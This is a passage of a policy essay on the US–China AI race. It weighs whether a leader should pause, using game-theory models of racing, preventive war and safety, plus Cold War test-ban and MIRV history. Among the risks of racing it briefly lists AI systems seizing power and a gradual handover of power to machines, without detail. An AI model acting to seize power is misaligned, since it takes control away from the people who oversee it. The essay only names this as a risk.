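Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) give a similar list in *Against racing to AGI*. They add that who wins must matter a great deal to a country's security and prosperity.

The claim that nobody can catch the leader is the hardest to defend, especially when a rival is close behind. A follower that crosses the threshold seven months later and gets the same feedback stays seven months behind, like the second of Kokotajlo's two cars. To shut the follower out for good, the leader would have to use those seven months against it, for example by cutting off its access to chips and knowledge or by disarming it while the leader still has the advantage. The argument therefore depends on what a government would do with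 its lead as well as on how AI progresses.

It is also unclear whether China is racing toward AGI. Chan told Congress that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about achieving AGI, but that Chinese policymakers and the industry as a whole care more about efficient models, wide adoption and AI in physical machines. He attributes this partly to Beijing's priorities and partly to a shortage of compute and capital. A country that neglects AGI only because it lacks chips might start pursuing it when it has more.

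Prasad and Welch think a pause would be dangerous even if nobody can win for good. They consider AI an indefinite race, in which there is no finish line, a competitor's position matters throughout and either side can recover from a loss, unlike definite races such as a marathon or colonising the Moon. If China drew level for a while and its leaders expected the opportunity to pass, they might feel they had to move against Taiwan now or never. Nick Mulder of Cornell University calls this pressure "temporal claustrophobia". One of his examples is Japan, whose leaders attacked in late 1941 partly because they expected to become ever more dependent on the United States.

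This argument also counts against Prasad and Welch's recommendation that the United States extend its lead as a deterrent. Chinese leaders who watched the gap widen every year would see their own opportunities disappearing, and might feel the same pressure to act.

### When a follower gives up

Economists have studied similar races between companies. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) begins with two firms competing for one patent, one of which starts slightly earlier. A firm's chance of making the discovery rises with its experience. One firm working alone would expect a profit, but if both kept going until the discovery, both would expect a loss.

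The follower drops out immediately, however short this head start is and even if its chance of making the discovery would have been almost as good as the leader's. Both firms can work out that the leader will be the first to gain enough experience to make staying worthwhile even against a competitor. From then on the leader is certain to stay, so the follower would have to leave, having wasted its money.

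A follower may keep racing if it can leapfrog the leader. Suppose the research has two stages, a preliminary invention and then a patentable design. If the follower is lucky enough to make the preliminary invention first, it becomes the favourite and the old leader may quit. Both firms may therefore find it worth racing through the first stage. A follower can also leapfrog if firms see each other's progress only after a delay, because it can catch up before the leader notices. As the delay shrinks to zero, the follower gives up.

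AI looks more like a race with leapfrogging. The lead among American laboratories has changed hands often, and laboratories keep their best models in-house for months, so rivals learn about progress late. The theory predicts that followers in this position will keep racing, and they have.

A pause would encourage followers further. In the basic patent model, a firm that stops research must leave the race for good, so the leader never gives the follower an opening by pausing. A real leader can stop for a year and then resume, which gives the follower a chance to leapfrog that it might not have had otherwise.

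States also risk more than firms do by quitting, since a state might lose its security while a firm in a patent race only stops spending. An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter in the two-stage race. The patent is worth 100, each firm in the second stage makes the final discovery at a rate of 0.5 a year, and the discount rate is 5 percent. Research costs 10 a year in the first stage and 20 in the second. If both firms reach the second stage, each can expect (0.5 × 100 − 20)/(0.05 + 2 × 0.5), or about 28.6.

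Once the leader is in the second stage, a follower still in the first continues only if its yearly rate of getting through the first stage, multiplied by 28.6, exceeds its cost of 10. This requires a rate of at least 0.35, or about a 30 percent chance in any one year. If losing costs the follower 100, as much as winning is worth, it will continue even if that chance is only 13 percent. If losing costs 1,000, a chance of about 2 percent is enough.

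A lead that looks unbeatable should make a company give up, but it may make a state try harder. Getting far ahead might therefore not end the race if the rival expects defeat to be ruinous.

### When a declining power strikes first

A follower that can't catch up might try to stop the leader by force. War destroys part of what states are fighting over, so a peaceful division could leave both better off. Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that states fight anyway because one whose power is growing can't bind itself to keep a bargain. Both sides would prefer a guarantee that the rising state won't exploit its future strength, but both know the guarantee would be worthless once that state is dominant (*Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, Political Violence at a Glance).

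Suppose two states share a benefit worth 1 each year. Either can choose to fight. Fighting destroys a fraction d of the benefit, and the winner takes the rest for good. State 1 is rising, and would win with probability p today but p + Δ next year. State 2 has to decide whether to attack now or wait. Powell shows that bargaining breaks down if

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

Here M₁ and M₂ are what each state can expect to get by fighting, B is the value of all present and future benefits, and δ is the weight a state gives to next year relative to this year. The left side measures how fast state 1's power is growing, and the right side is the total the two states save by not fighting.

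State 1 can try to keep the peace by offering state 2 everything this year and a share in later years. But state 2 won't believe a promise that leaves state 1 with less next year than it could then get by fighting. If state 1's power grows by more than the two sides save by not fighting, state 1's best believable offer is worth less to state 2 than attacking now.

For very patient states (δ close to 1), the condition becomes Δ > d/(1 − d). The more destructive the war, the larger the shift in power has to be:

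| Share of the benefit that war destroys | Rise in the rival's chance of winning that makes attacking worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 2% | More than 2 percentage points |
| 10% | More than 11 points |
| 20% | More than 25 points |
| One third | More than 50 points |
| Half or more | No rise is large enough |

If the United States and China had equal chances in a war today, and one of them expected AI to make the other certain to win later, it would expect its own chance of winning to fall by 50 points. It would then attack if it expected war to destroy less than a third of what was at stake. A nuclear war would destroy far more than that, which is a strong reason to doubt that either country would start one deliberately. But the model assumes that both sides know these numbers, and a government that thought it could keep the war limited might still attack.

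An advantage to striking first has a similar effect. Suppose a state's chance of winning is f higher if it attacks first and f lower if its rival does. Patient states then fight when 2f(1 − d) > d, because a state that holds back lets its rival attack first. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, describes such an advantage in ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*. Whoever first gets strong AI for cyber operations can repair its own software before others attack it, or plant flaws in others' software. He calls this advantage "significant but perishable". Even a brittle lead can therefore give its holder a reason to act quickly.

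Powell also considers bargaining over things that are themselves sources of power, such as the Golan Heights in 1967. An AI leader that slows down makes this kind of concession, because it gives up some future strength along with present progress. James Fearon, whose work Powell extends, found that such concessions needn't lead to war if each one shifts power only slightly. They can lead to war when control of one place, such as a mountain pass, suddenly changes who would win. In Powell's version, the jump in power has to be at least d/(1 − d) for this to happen, the same size as in the table. If AI capabilities translate gradually into power, two countries could bargain over small changes in pace. A threshold at which power suddenly jumps would be like the pass, and each country would find it much harder to let the other cross it first.

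### Sabotage

Sabotage is much less destructive than war. A cyberattack that ruined a training run might do so little damage that even a small expected shift in power would justify it. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2025 that states deter each other by threatening to disable any project that aims at dominance, with cyberattacks or, if necessary, strikes on data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite this proposal when discussing the danger of preventive war, which they think is greatest when a country cannot credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate others. They also cautiously suggest that carefully designed deterrence could be an alternative to racing.

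Powell's condition overstates the appeal of sabotage, because it assumes that force settles the contest for good. A laboratory that loses a training run can start another, probably with better security. The saboteur would have to strike repeatedly, and any attack could lead to retaliation.

For deterrence to work, the follower would also have to know when the leader is nearing the threshold. If the leader's best research systems are secret, the follower can't tell a harmless project from a decisive one, and it may attack too late or on suspicion alone. Letting rivals see more would reduce false alarms, but it would also show them what to attack.

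Powell also describes how a state that can deter its rival may still attack, because paying for deterrence forever would cost more than removing the threat once. President Eisenhower worried about this in 1953, when considering the cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union indefinitely. An AI race with no finish line could similarly tempt one side to attack if it found the race increasingly hard to afford.

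### Whether anyone can win for good

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that building AGI first would let a country dominate everyone else. If it wouldn't, they point out, the winner could not control the other nations combined, and those nations might eventually catch up, so losing the race would be much less frightening.

Most of their case holds even if a decisive advantage is possible. They accept for the sake of argument that AGI is feasible soon and would give its controller such an advantage, but argue that racing is still a mistake because of the risks it adds. These include preventive war, AI systems that seize power, misuse by whoever controls AGI, a cascade of disruptions that society can't recover from, and a gradual transfer of power to machines. Supporters of racing reply that safety researchers need powerful systems to study, so slowing down AI would also slow down safety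 research. That reply is partly right, but it doesn't address preventive war or misuse.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how supporters of racing see the choice:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **We hold back** | 3 for us, 3 for them | 0 for us, 4 for them |
| **We race** | 4 for us, 0 for them | 2 for us, 2 for them |

With these payoffs, each side does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. Only the order of the payoffs matters. If the dangers of racing lowered the payoff for racing alone from 4 to below 3, each side would do best to hold back as long as it expected the other to do so. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may make sense against an opponent that is certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible and that racing makes an opponent more likely to race too.

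In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin rejects the idea that the race has a finish line. He argues that AI develops continuously, that competitors will replicate whatever the leader builds, and that any software advantage is temporary. He says the gap between American and Chinese models has shrunk from 12–14 months to two or three, but most careful estimates put it at around seven. His evidence comes from before any self-improvement threshold, so it can't show how long a lead would last after one.

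Graylin's point about the military is stronger. The US armed forces can take more than a year to approve a model for use at a high security level. He cites reports that American planners used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then 20 months old, for operations against Iran. If approval takes longer than rivals need to catch up, a lead of a few months may be gone before the military can use it. The leader could skip the testing, but Graylin thinks that would make sense only for an all-out surprise attack, to which China would respond with devastating force.

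Graylin prefers to compare AI competition to a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together but either can catch a hare alone. In his comparison, the United States is chasing the stag of superintelligence alone while China collects hares by putting ordinary AI to work. The comparison doesn't quite fit, because the hunters would share a stag but two rivals can't share permanent dominance. It works better if the stag is joint restraint. Each side would then gain by holding back, but only if it trusted the other to do the same.

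### Why a larger lead does not reassure

If the fear of falling behind drives racing, a longer lead should make pausing easier. Amodei argues in "We Must Pace the Frontier" that the size of the American lead limits how much democracies can slow down, so they should make the lead as large as possible. Qian, a researcher at the AI policy organisation GovAI, heard the same view from several people in Washington and asked them how large a lead would be enough, but none had a clear answer.

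In clips played in Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), Treasury Secretary Bessent says China is "trailing substantially", while Interior Secretary Burgum says the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". These statements are consistent if losing would be permanent, since even a small chance of it could then justify racing despite a comfortable lead.

Qian's explanation is that people judge the lead by more than model capabilities. They also worry about China's other advantages, some of which are supposed to help it catch up and others to let it win even with weaker models. Qian thinks many of these worries confuse ambitions with achievements, or resources with useful capabilities.

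Some of China's apparent advantages in AI are smaller than people assume. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and more power doesn't help a laboratory that lacks advanced chips. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, which weakens the fear that such researchers are returning home in large numbers. Data is also less of an advantage, because both countries' laboratories train largely on the same, mostly Western, internet, and only about 1.1 percent of web content is in Chinese.

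Qian's corrections are convincing for a pause of a year or so, which is too short for new engineers or power stations to make much difference, but they are less reassuring about a longer one. Some of Washington's anxiety rests on bad information, but better information might not remove it. In Powell's model, both states know everything about each other and still fight if power is shifting fast enough. A US government could believe that China was exactly seven months behind and still refuse to pause, because it feared what China would do if it ever got ahead.

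Domestic politics can add to the pressure to race. Powell shows that a governing faction may choose conflict even when the country as a whole would gain from a settlement, if winning improves the faction's chance of staying in power. A president who expected voters to blame him for losing to China might refuse a pause for the same reason.

"Get ahead first" therefore has no natural stopping point. A larger lead in frontier models doesn't resolve worries about Chinese factories or power stations, and nobody has named a lead that would be enough. As Qian notes, one way to widen the gap is to push American AI forward through recursive self-improvement, but that is one of the main worries of people who want a slowdown. The United States would be doing the most dangerous research now so that it could delay that research later.

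Amodei's proposal would slow American research only as far as the American lead allows, while Washington tries to keep that lead as large as possible. A Chinese official could easily see pacing as a continuation of the existing American strategy, which Graylin describes as "defined by denial and containment", since China would stay behind whether or not the United States slowed down. In Powell's terms, every measure that widens the gap before a pause also increases the shift in power that China has to fear, which gives China more reason to race or to sabotage.

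## Past arms competitions in which a lead was thought lasting or short-lived

During the Cold War, the United States led the Soviet Union in several weapons technologies and had to decide whether to accept limits on them. Declassified records show how long officials expected these leads to last. Some who expected a short lead favoured limits because they thought they had little to give up, while others who expected the same wanted to keep developing the weapons.

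### The atomic monopoly, 1945–1949

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 to August 1949. Major General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime bomb project, wanted to stay ahead. Groves (1945), in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, wrote that the country would be "much safer" if it continued to lead. American policymakers, officers and scientists soon became obsessed with how long another country would need to build a bomb, as Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* recounts. Their estimates for the Soviet Union varied widely:

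| Forecaster | Year | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Groves, to a Senate committee | 1945 | 20 to 60 years |
| Irving Langmuir, a Nobel laureate who had visited the Soviet Union | 1946 | About 3 years |
| Frederick Seitz and Hans Bethe, who had worked on the American bomb | 1946 | About 5 years for any determined country |
| US intelligence analysts | 1946 | Between 1950 and 1953 |

The Groves and Langmuir figures come from Time's *Science*, the Seitz and Bethe figures from a later Time article, and the intelligence estimate from a history on the CIA's website. Marginal Revolution's *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon* (2010) adds that the Joint Chiefs of Staff expected a Soviet bomb in the mid- to late 1950s, and that only the Air Force got the date right.

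The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Houghton, in a dissertation on American atomic intelligence, writes that this took half the time that intelligence had predicted. That is fair for the latest date in the official estimate, but the earliest date was only months off. The analysts had very little evidence and left their estimate largely unchanged for almost three years, so they may have come that close by luck.

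Groves based his long estimate on how much industry the American project had needed and, according to War on the Rocks, on American industrialists' advice that the Soviet Union lacked the necessary infrastructure. He was relying on the part of the lead that was hardest to copy, much as people do today when they point to China's shortage of advanced chips. But he badly underestimated how fast a determined state could build what it lacked. Spies also helped the Soviet project, with what Ord (2022) calls dramatic success, and in August 1945 the US government had itself published a general account of how to make a bomb.

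People who thought the American lead in atomic weapons was brittle were more willing to give it up. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, led a group who believed that the bomb's secrets were scientific and that nobody could monopolise them forever, and who favoured international control. Groves wanted the United States to keep making bombs until there was a workable international policy, with inspectors who could go "into every man's house", as Time reported.

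In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented the American plan for international control of atomic energy to the United Nations. An international authority would take charge of dangerous atomic activities, and the United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the weapons first. In December it refused to endorse the plan, which it feared would preserve the American monopoly.

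Historians disagree about whether the Truman administration meant the plan seriously or expected Moscow to refuse it. Either way, the plan put most of the risk on the Soviet Union, which was behind. Soviet scientists would have had to stop work while the Americans still had bombs, and Soviet leaders would have had to trust the Americans to disarm later. A follower that expects to catch up within a few years has little reason to accept such terms.

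A monopoly that would soon end also gave its holder a reason to use force. Groves wrote in January 1946 that a truly realistic United States would destroy an unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before it became a threat. The government never adopted this as policy, and its strategy paper NSC-68 rejected preventive war in April 1950, after the monopoly had ended. Part of the reason may be that few officials felt any urgency, since early plans for containing the Soviet Union assumed it was about ten years from a usable bomb. The monopoly lasted four years, and the United States neither traded it for an agreement nor used it to stop the Soviet programme.

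### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958–1961

By 1957 the United States and the Soviet Union both had hydrogen bombs, but American designers could get more explosive power out of a warhead of a given weight. The State Department's *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957) records President Eisenhower telling the physicist Isidor Rabi and other advisers that he had often argued that if the United States was ahead, it should agree to stop testing "in order to freeze our advantage".

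Rabi believed the United States had an advantage because Soviet long-range missile warheads would share a weakness of early American ones, so a nuclear explosion within several miles could set them off too early and with little force. If the Soviets kept testing, they seemed certain to find the feature their warheads lacked. American weapons would improve too, but the Soviets would catch up. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, objected that the Soviets could always steal American secrets. General Andrew Goodpaster, who wrote the record, asked how anyone could be sure the Soviets weren't testing in secret.

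The State Department's *Report of the National Security Council Ad Hoc Working Group* contains the findings of a panel under Bethe that examined a halt to nuclear testing in March 1958. The panel expected the United States to be ahead in nearly all weight classes at the end of the year. But the explosive power of a warhead of any given weight had a practical limit, and the Americans had almost reached it for heavy warheads. The Soviets were further from the limit and would probably improve faster. The two sides would end up with comparable weapons if both kept testing indefinitely, and leaks and espionage would narrow the gap over time even if both stopped. The panel couldn't agree on whether a halt would help or hurt the United States militarily.

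Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, accepted most of this forecast but opposed a halt to testing. In *Memorandum From the Deputy Secretary of Defense (Quarles)*, he expected the gap to close with or without tests, though more slowly without them. But he denied that a lead in warhead design was a good measure of military strength, because the Soviets could make up for worse warheads with larger rockets or more of them. He also argued that a halt would interrupt American work on missile defence, later generations of missiles and small battlefield weapons. An unforeseen breakthrough, if one was possible, would in his view favour the country that worked harder, kept its secrets better and was more willing to cheat.

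In April 1958, by contrast, the President's Science Advisory Committee concluded that a halt to testing would keep the United States technically superior for at least several years, and that continued testing could not. It recommended a halt as soon as possible after that year's American test series. The Joint Chiefs of Staff were not persuaded. In March, their *Nuclear Testing* (1958) had estimated that the United States could stay ahead in numbers of weapons until about 1964 if a moratorium covered only tests. But their chairman, Twining, in *Memorandum From Twining to McElroy*, called it "fallacious" to assume that present superiority would last, and warned that secret Soviet tests could quickly make American weapons obsolete.

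Almost everyone involved thought the lead was temporary. They disagreed about whether the Soviets would cheat and whether the lead in warhead design was the one that mattered, and those disagreements affected who favoured a halt more than views on how long the lead would last.

The Soviet Union announced at the end of March that it was stopping its nuclear tests. In August, Eisenhower offered to stop for a year if the Soviets and the British did the same, and talks on a permanent ban opened in Geneva on 31 October. All three countries rushed through more tests in the two months before the talks. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, attribute Eisenhower's decision largely to fear of radioactive fallout and to world opinion. He had complained in 1954 that everybody thought Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". His wish to freeze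 the American advantage was one motive among several, and the records don't show that it was the main one.

### How the moratorium ended

The negotiators spent much of the next three years arguing about detection. The Bethe panel had wanted about 70 monitoring stations inside the Soviet Union and China, with mobile inspection teams. Even then, about 300 of the roughly 2,500 earth tremors a year above a certain size could have been either earthquakes or bombs. James Killian, Eisenhower's science adviser, reported in 1959 that a cheater could, at great expense, make the signal from an underground explosion at least ten times weaker. He concluded in *Memorandum From Killian to Eisenhower* that a monitoring system might at most make evasion very costly and uncertain.

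The military's position depended on whether a ban would preserve the American lead. Twining (1960), in *Memorandum From Twining to Gates*, conceded that an enforceable ban could in theory favour the United States by prolonging its lead in weapons. But he thought a good-faith agreement would bind only open societies, where governments would struggle to hide violations.

In July 1961, a panel under the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky reviewed the options for President Kennedy. Its findings, in the State Department's *Report of the Ad Hoc Panel on Nuclear Testing*, show how much the value of a pause depended on what the rival did:

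| What each side does | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Neither tests | The United States keeps some superiority for some time |
| Only the Soviets test, secretly and underground | The Soviets could move ahead after three or four years of extensive testing |
| Both test | Both reach about the same level fairly soon |

The panel had no proof either way of whether the Soviets had cheated. It found no American test urgent enough for a reasonable delay to matter. That summer Kennedy nevertheless told his National Security Council that the country should "clearly resume testing fairly soon", according to Bundy's (1961) *Memorandum of Minutes of the 490th Meeting of the National Security Council*.

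The Soviet Union was the first to resume nuclear testing, on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin. The United States followed with underground tests two weeks later. Burr and Montford emphasise pressure on Khrushchev from the Soviet military. According to the State Department's *Brief of Special National Intelligence Estimate* (1961), American intelligence officials also saw growing technical reasons for the Soviets to test, of which missile defence was probably the most urgent. The two explanations are compatible, and the Panofsky panel had already observed that the state of Soviet warhead technology gave Moscow a strong incentive to test. A follower has more reason to end a halt when the halt does more to preserve the leader's advantage.

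The warhead lead did not last through the tests that followed. Bethe, Foster and colleagues found "a highly sophisticated nuclear weapons technology" in the Soviet series (*Report of Foreign Weapons Evaluation Group*). Glenn Seaborg, by then chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, was asked who was ahead and replied that it was almost impossible to give a meaningful answer (State Department, *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*). By July 1963, the Soviets seemed to be ahead in the most powerful warheads and about level between two and ten megatons, according to the CIA's *DCI Briefing to Joint Chiefs of Staff* (1963).

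American officials later complained that Soviet designers had spent the moratorium preparing for atmospheric tests, while American laboratories had worked on devices that they could stockpile without testing. The Bethe panel had foreseen that laboratory staff would build up a backlog of ideas to try after a halt if they thought it was temporary, and that the laboratories would quickly deteriorate if staff thought it was permanent. A moratorium can therefore shift the balance even if nobody breaks it, because one side may expect it to end sooner than the other does.

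The three governments did reach an agreement in August 1963, after the lead had largely disappeared. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater but allowed them underground, where verification had been hardest. Near parity may have made the treaty easier to accept, but Burr and Montford give more weight to the Cuban Missile Crisis and to fears that more countries would get nuclear weapons.

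### Missiles with several warheads

In the late 1960s American engineers developed the multiple independently targetable reentry vehicle (MIRV), which allows one missile to send several warheads to different targets. The United States first tested the system in 1968 and deployed it in 1970. The Soviet Union had not yet tested one when the two countries began the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in November 1969.

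Some Americans wanted to stop MIRVs before the technology spread. The House Subcommittee on National Security Policy and Scientific Developments held hearings in the summer of 1969 and considered whether a moratorium was approaching a "point of no return". Rivals could watch missile tests from a distance, but satellites couldn't count the warheads inside a missile. A ban was therefore easiest to verify before testing finished, when the leader had not yet fully secured its lead.

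In March 1970, Ronald Spiers, a State Department official, advised in *Preferred Limitations in SALT* that banning MIRVs and keeping missile defences very small would best serve American security. He wanted the American negotiators to keep the option of a ban open and find out what the Soviets would accept, though he did not claim that a ban was achievable.

Each side then made a proposal that suited its own position. In April the United States proposed to ban the testing and deployment of MIRVs, with inspections inside each country. The ban would have stopped the Soviets before their first test, and they had long rejected such inspections. The Soviets proposed to ban production and deployment but allow testing, which would have let them learn what the Americans already knew. Neither side accepted the other's terms.

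The agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972 limited the number of missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile. American officials defended it in the *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), which listed warheads among the areas of American superiority. They argued that the United States was "stopping at least part of [the Soviets'] programs while we continue our own programs". The agreement applied Eisenhower's idea of freezing an advantage, but only to the weapons in which the Soviets were gaining.

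The Soviets began deploying MIRVs around 1975, about five years after the Americans, and their rockets could carry much heavier loads. According to a Department of Defense history, a couple of hundred accurate Soviet missiles with MIRVs could have destroyed America's most accurate land-based missiles in a surprise attack. The United States had developed a technology that its rival was in some ways better placed to exploit. An AI leader could make the same mistake if its rival copies its model and has more factories and robots to use it in.

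Henry Kissinger, who had overseen the negotiations as Nixon's national security adviser, told reporters in December 1974 that he wished he had "thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully". Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009) calls this the closest he came to second-guessing his record on arms control.

Accounts of the motives differ. The 1972 notes suggest that Washington deliberately tried to keep its lead, but they were meant to defend the agreement, and officials may have made it look more calculated than it was. *Negotiating from Weakness, 1969–1975*, a chapter in a biography of the negotiator Paul Nitze, presents Nixon and Kissinger as wanting a deal to improve relations with Moscow and caring little about its details. Kieninger (2016), in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, uses the phrase "MIRV-Mistake". Nobody knows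 whether the Soviets would have accepted a ban on better terms, so the regret doesn't prove that Washington missed an opportunity.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Nuclear tests were much easier to detect than AI development is. American instruments outside the Soviet Union could reliably detect explosions of ten kilotons or more in the air or at the surface. A satellite can photograph a data centre, but it can't show whether the chips inside are training a stronger model or serving customers. An AI pause is therefore more like a ban on underground tests or on MIRVs that a country has already tested, the two limits that negotiators found hardest to verify.

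No earlier weapon helped design its successor. Physicists learned from tests how to build better bombs, but they had to do the design work themselves. Warhead design also had a practical limit, which is why the Bethe panel could expect the Soviets to catch up. AI already does some AI research, and nobody has found a comparable limit to its capabilities, so an AI leader might pull away where a nuclear leader could not. If AI progress instead runs into diminishing returns, Eisenhower's argument becomes more relevant, because a joint halt would preserve a lead that further racing would erode.

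The value of a lead also depends on what the follower needs. The Bethe panel expected the Soviets to have warheads for most of their major military needs by the end of 1958, even though they would still be behind in nearly every weight class. Once a country could destroy its rival's cities, better warheads added less to its security. Better AI may likewise add less in some uses once it is good enough, though probably not in cyber defence.

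AI secrets probably leak faster than nuclear secrets did, because AI companies sell access to their models and so expose them to distillation, while the US government had no reason to sell its warhead designs. Even against that secrecy, the Soviets took only four years to end the US atomic monopoly, and they deployed MIRVs about five years after the US did.

Those leads were also long compared with today's leads in AI. Test-ban talks opened in October 1958, and the governments took almost five years to agree on a partial ban. With a lead of about seven months over China, the United States could not count on still being ahead after negotiations that long.

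## Deciding whether to pause: what formal models show

A leader that knows how durable its lead is still has to weigh what a pause would gain against what it might lose. The following illustration uses invented numbers to show how much durability can matter.

Suppose a pause would cut the chance of an AI catastrophe by 5 percentage points and raise the chance of losing the lead by 20 points. Losing the lead does 1 unit of harm if the loss is permanent and 0.1 units if the leader can recover. If a catastrophe does C units of harm, pausing is worthwhile when 0.05 × C is greater than 0.20 times the expected harm from losing the lead.

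| Chance that the loss is permanent | Expected cost of losing the lead | Cost of the extra 20 points | Pausing pays if C exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 | 0.20 × 0.19 = 0.038 | 0.038 / 0.05 = 0.76 |
| 90% | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91 | 0.20 × 0.91 = 0.182 | 0.182 / 0.05 = 3.64 |

A leader that considers a catastrophe twice as bad as permanent defeat should therefore pause only if the chance of permanence is below about 44 percent. A leader that considers a catastrophe ten times as bad should pause however likely permanence is. The size of the safety gain matters just as much. If the pause cut the chance of catastrophe by only 1 point, for example because a reckless rival was close behind, C would have to exceed 3.8 to justify pausing at a 10 percent chance of permanence, and 18.2 at 90 percent.

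The example takes the probabilities as given, but they depend on how the rival responds. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a formal version of the "suicide region" argument, concludes that the amount of damage a catastrophe would do has no effect on when states deploy AGI. Both sides would suffer the same damage whoever deployed it, so the damage cancels out when a state compares deploying first with letting its rival deploy first. The chance of catastrophe still matters. A failed deployment yields no prize, so states wait until the prize is larger. The damage cancels only if the rival would otherwise deploy an equally dangerous system at the same moment.

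### How a close race erodes safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

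Suppose every team knows how capable the others are, and the leader is Δ ahead of the second team. If the leader's safety level, and so its chance of success, is s, the second team can win only by setting its own safety at least Δ lower, which gives it at most an s − Δ chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e), where e is enmity and 1 − e is the value of a rival's success. It won't challenge the leader as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, or s is at most Δ/e. The leader therefore sets its safety at Δ/e, or at 1 if its lead is larger than the enmity. A leader half a unit ahead runs a 50 percent risk of disaster if enmity is 1, but none if enmity is 0.5.

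Enmity in this model is the harm from losing to a rival divided by the harm from a disaster, so it is higher when losing is permanent. With the harm from losing taken from the break-even example and the harm from a disaster set at 1, enmity would be 0.19 if a lost lead was probably recoverable and 0.91 if the loss was probably permanent. A lead of 0.19 would be enough for complete safety in the first case, but in the second, a leader with that lead would take a 79 percent risk of disaster. If a disaster was ten times as bad as a permanent loss, enmity would never exceed 0.1, and the same lead would be enough for complete safety in both cases.

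Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowing more about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum µ. A high µ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| µ | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
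|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A team that doesn't know any team's capability, including its own, has to choose its precautions for an average race. If it learns that it is weak, it has reason to take more risk. If all capabilities are public, a strong leader will also take more risk when it sees a rival close behind. But a leader that sees it is far ahead can be careful with less risk of losing, so public knowledge is sometimes safer than private knowledge, as in the last row.

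In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) describe how revealing rivals' capabilities leads states to compete less if they discover they are far apart and harder if they discover they are close. Whether publishing the gap between the United States and China makes the race safer would then depend on the size of the gap. It might help if the lead was longer than Chinese or American leaders feared.

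The model offers little guidance on the timing of a pause because its teams choose their precautions once, can't respond to each other afterwards, and don't become safer by waiting. It also caps enmity at 1, the level at which a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster, so it leaves out governments that would consider a rival's victory worse.

### Why a frontrunner may pause while the laggard races

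Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would be in a state's own interest. Two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, each choose once between racing and pausing. Their choice depends on:

- the capability gap between them, Δ;
- the winner's advantage, W, which runs from 0 if the loser is just as well off as the winner to 1 if the winner takes everything;
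- the cost of losing control of superintelligence, C, relative to a safe win worth 1;
- technological uncertainty, σ.

If both states choose the same policy, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where e here is the mathematical constant. A state that races while the other pauses gets a boost of 0.15 on the capability scale. If a racing state wins, there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe for both states. If a pausing state wins, there is no such risk. "Pause" in this model means developing more slowly with full precautions, rather than stopping, and someone always builds superintelligence in the end.

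With a gap of 0.2, an uncertainty of 0.1 and a winner who takes everything, the frontrunner wins 88 percent of the time if both states race and 62 percent of the time if it pauses alone. Pausing raises its chance of losing by 26 percentage points but cuts the chance of catastrophe from 15 percent to just under 6, because only a victory for the laggard can then cause one. This is the same kind of trade as in the break-even example, and pausing is the better choice once C exceeds about 1.4.

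If the laggard pauses along with the frontrunner, it wins only 12 percent of the time. Racing raises that to 38 percent but brings a 6 percent chance of catastrophe, so the laggard prefers to race unless C exceeds about 3.6. When C is between 1.4 and 3.6, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races, even though both fear a catastrophe equally. The frontrunner would probably win anyway, so racing mainly adds danger for it, while racing gives the laggard its best chance of winning.

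Roussel and colleagues call this situation subversion. The other three are preemption, in which both states race, safe harmony, in which both pause, and trust, in which each state will do whatever it expects the other to do. Their formulas give the following ranges for C when uncertainty is 0.1:

| Capability gap | C if W = 1 | C if W = 0.7 | Stable outcome |
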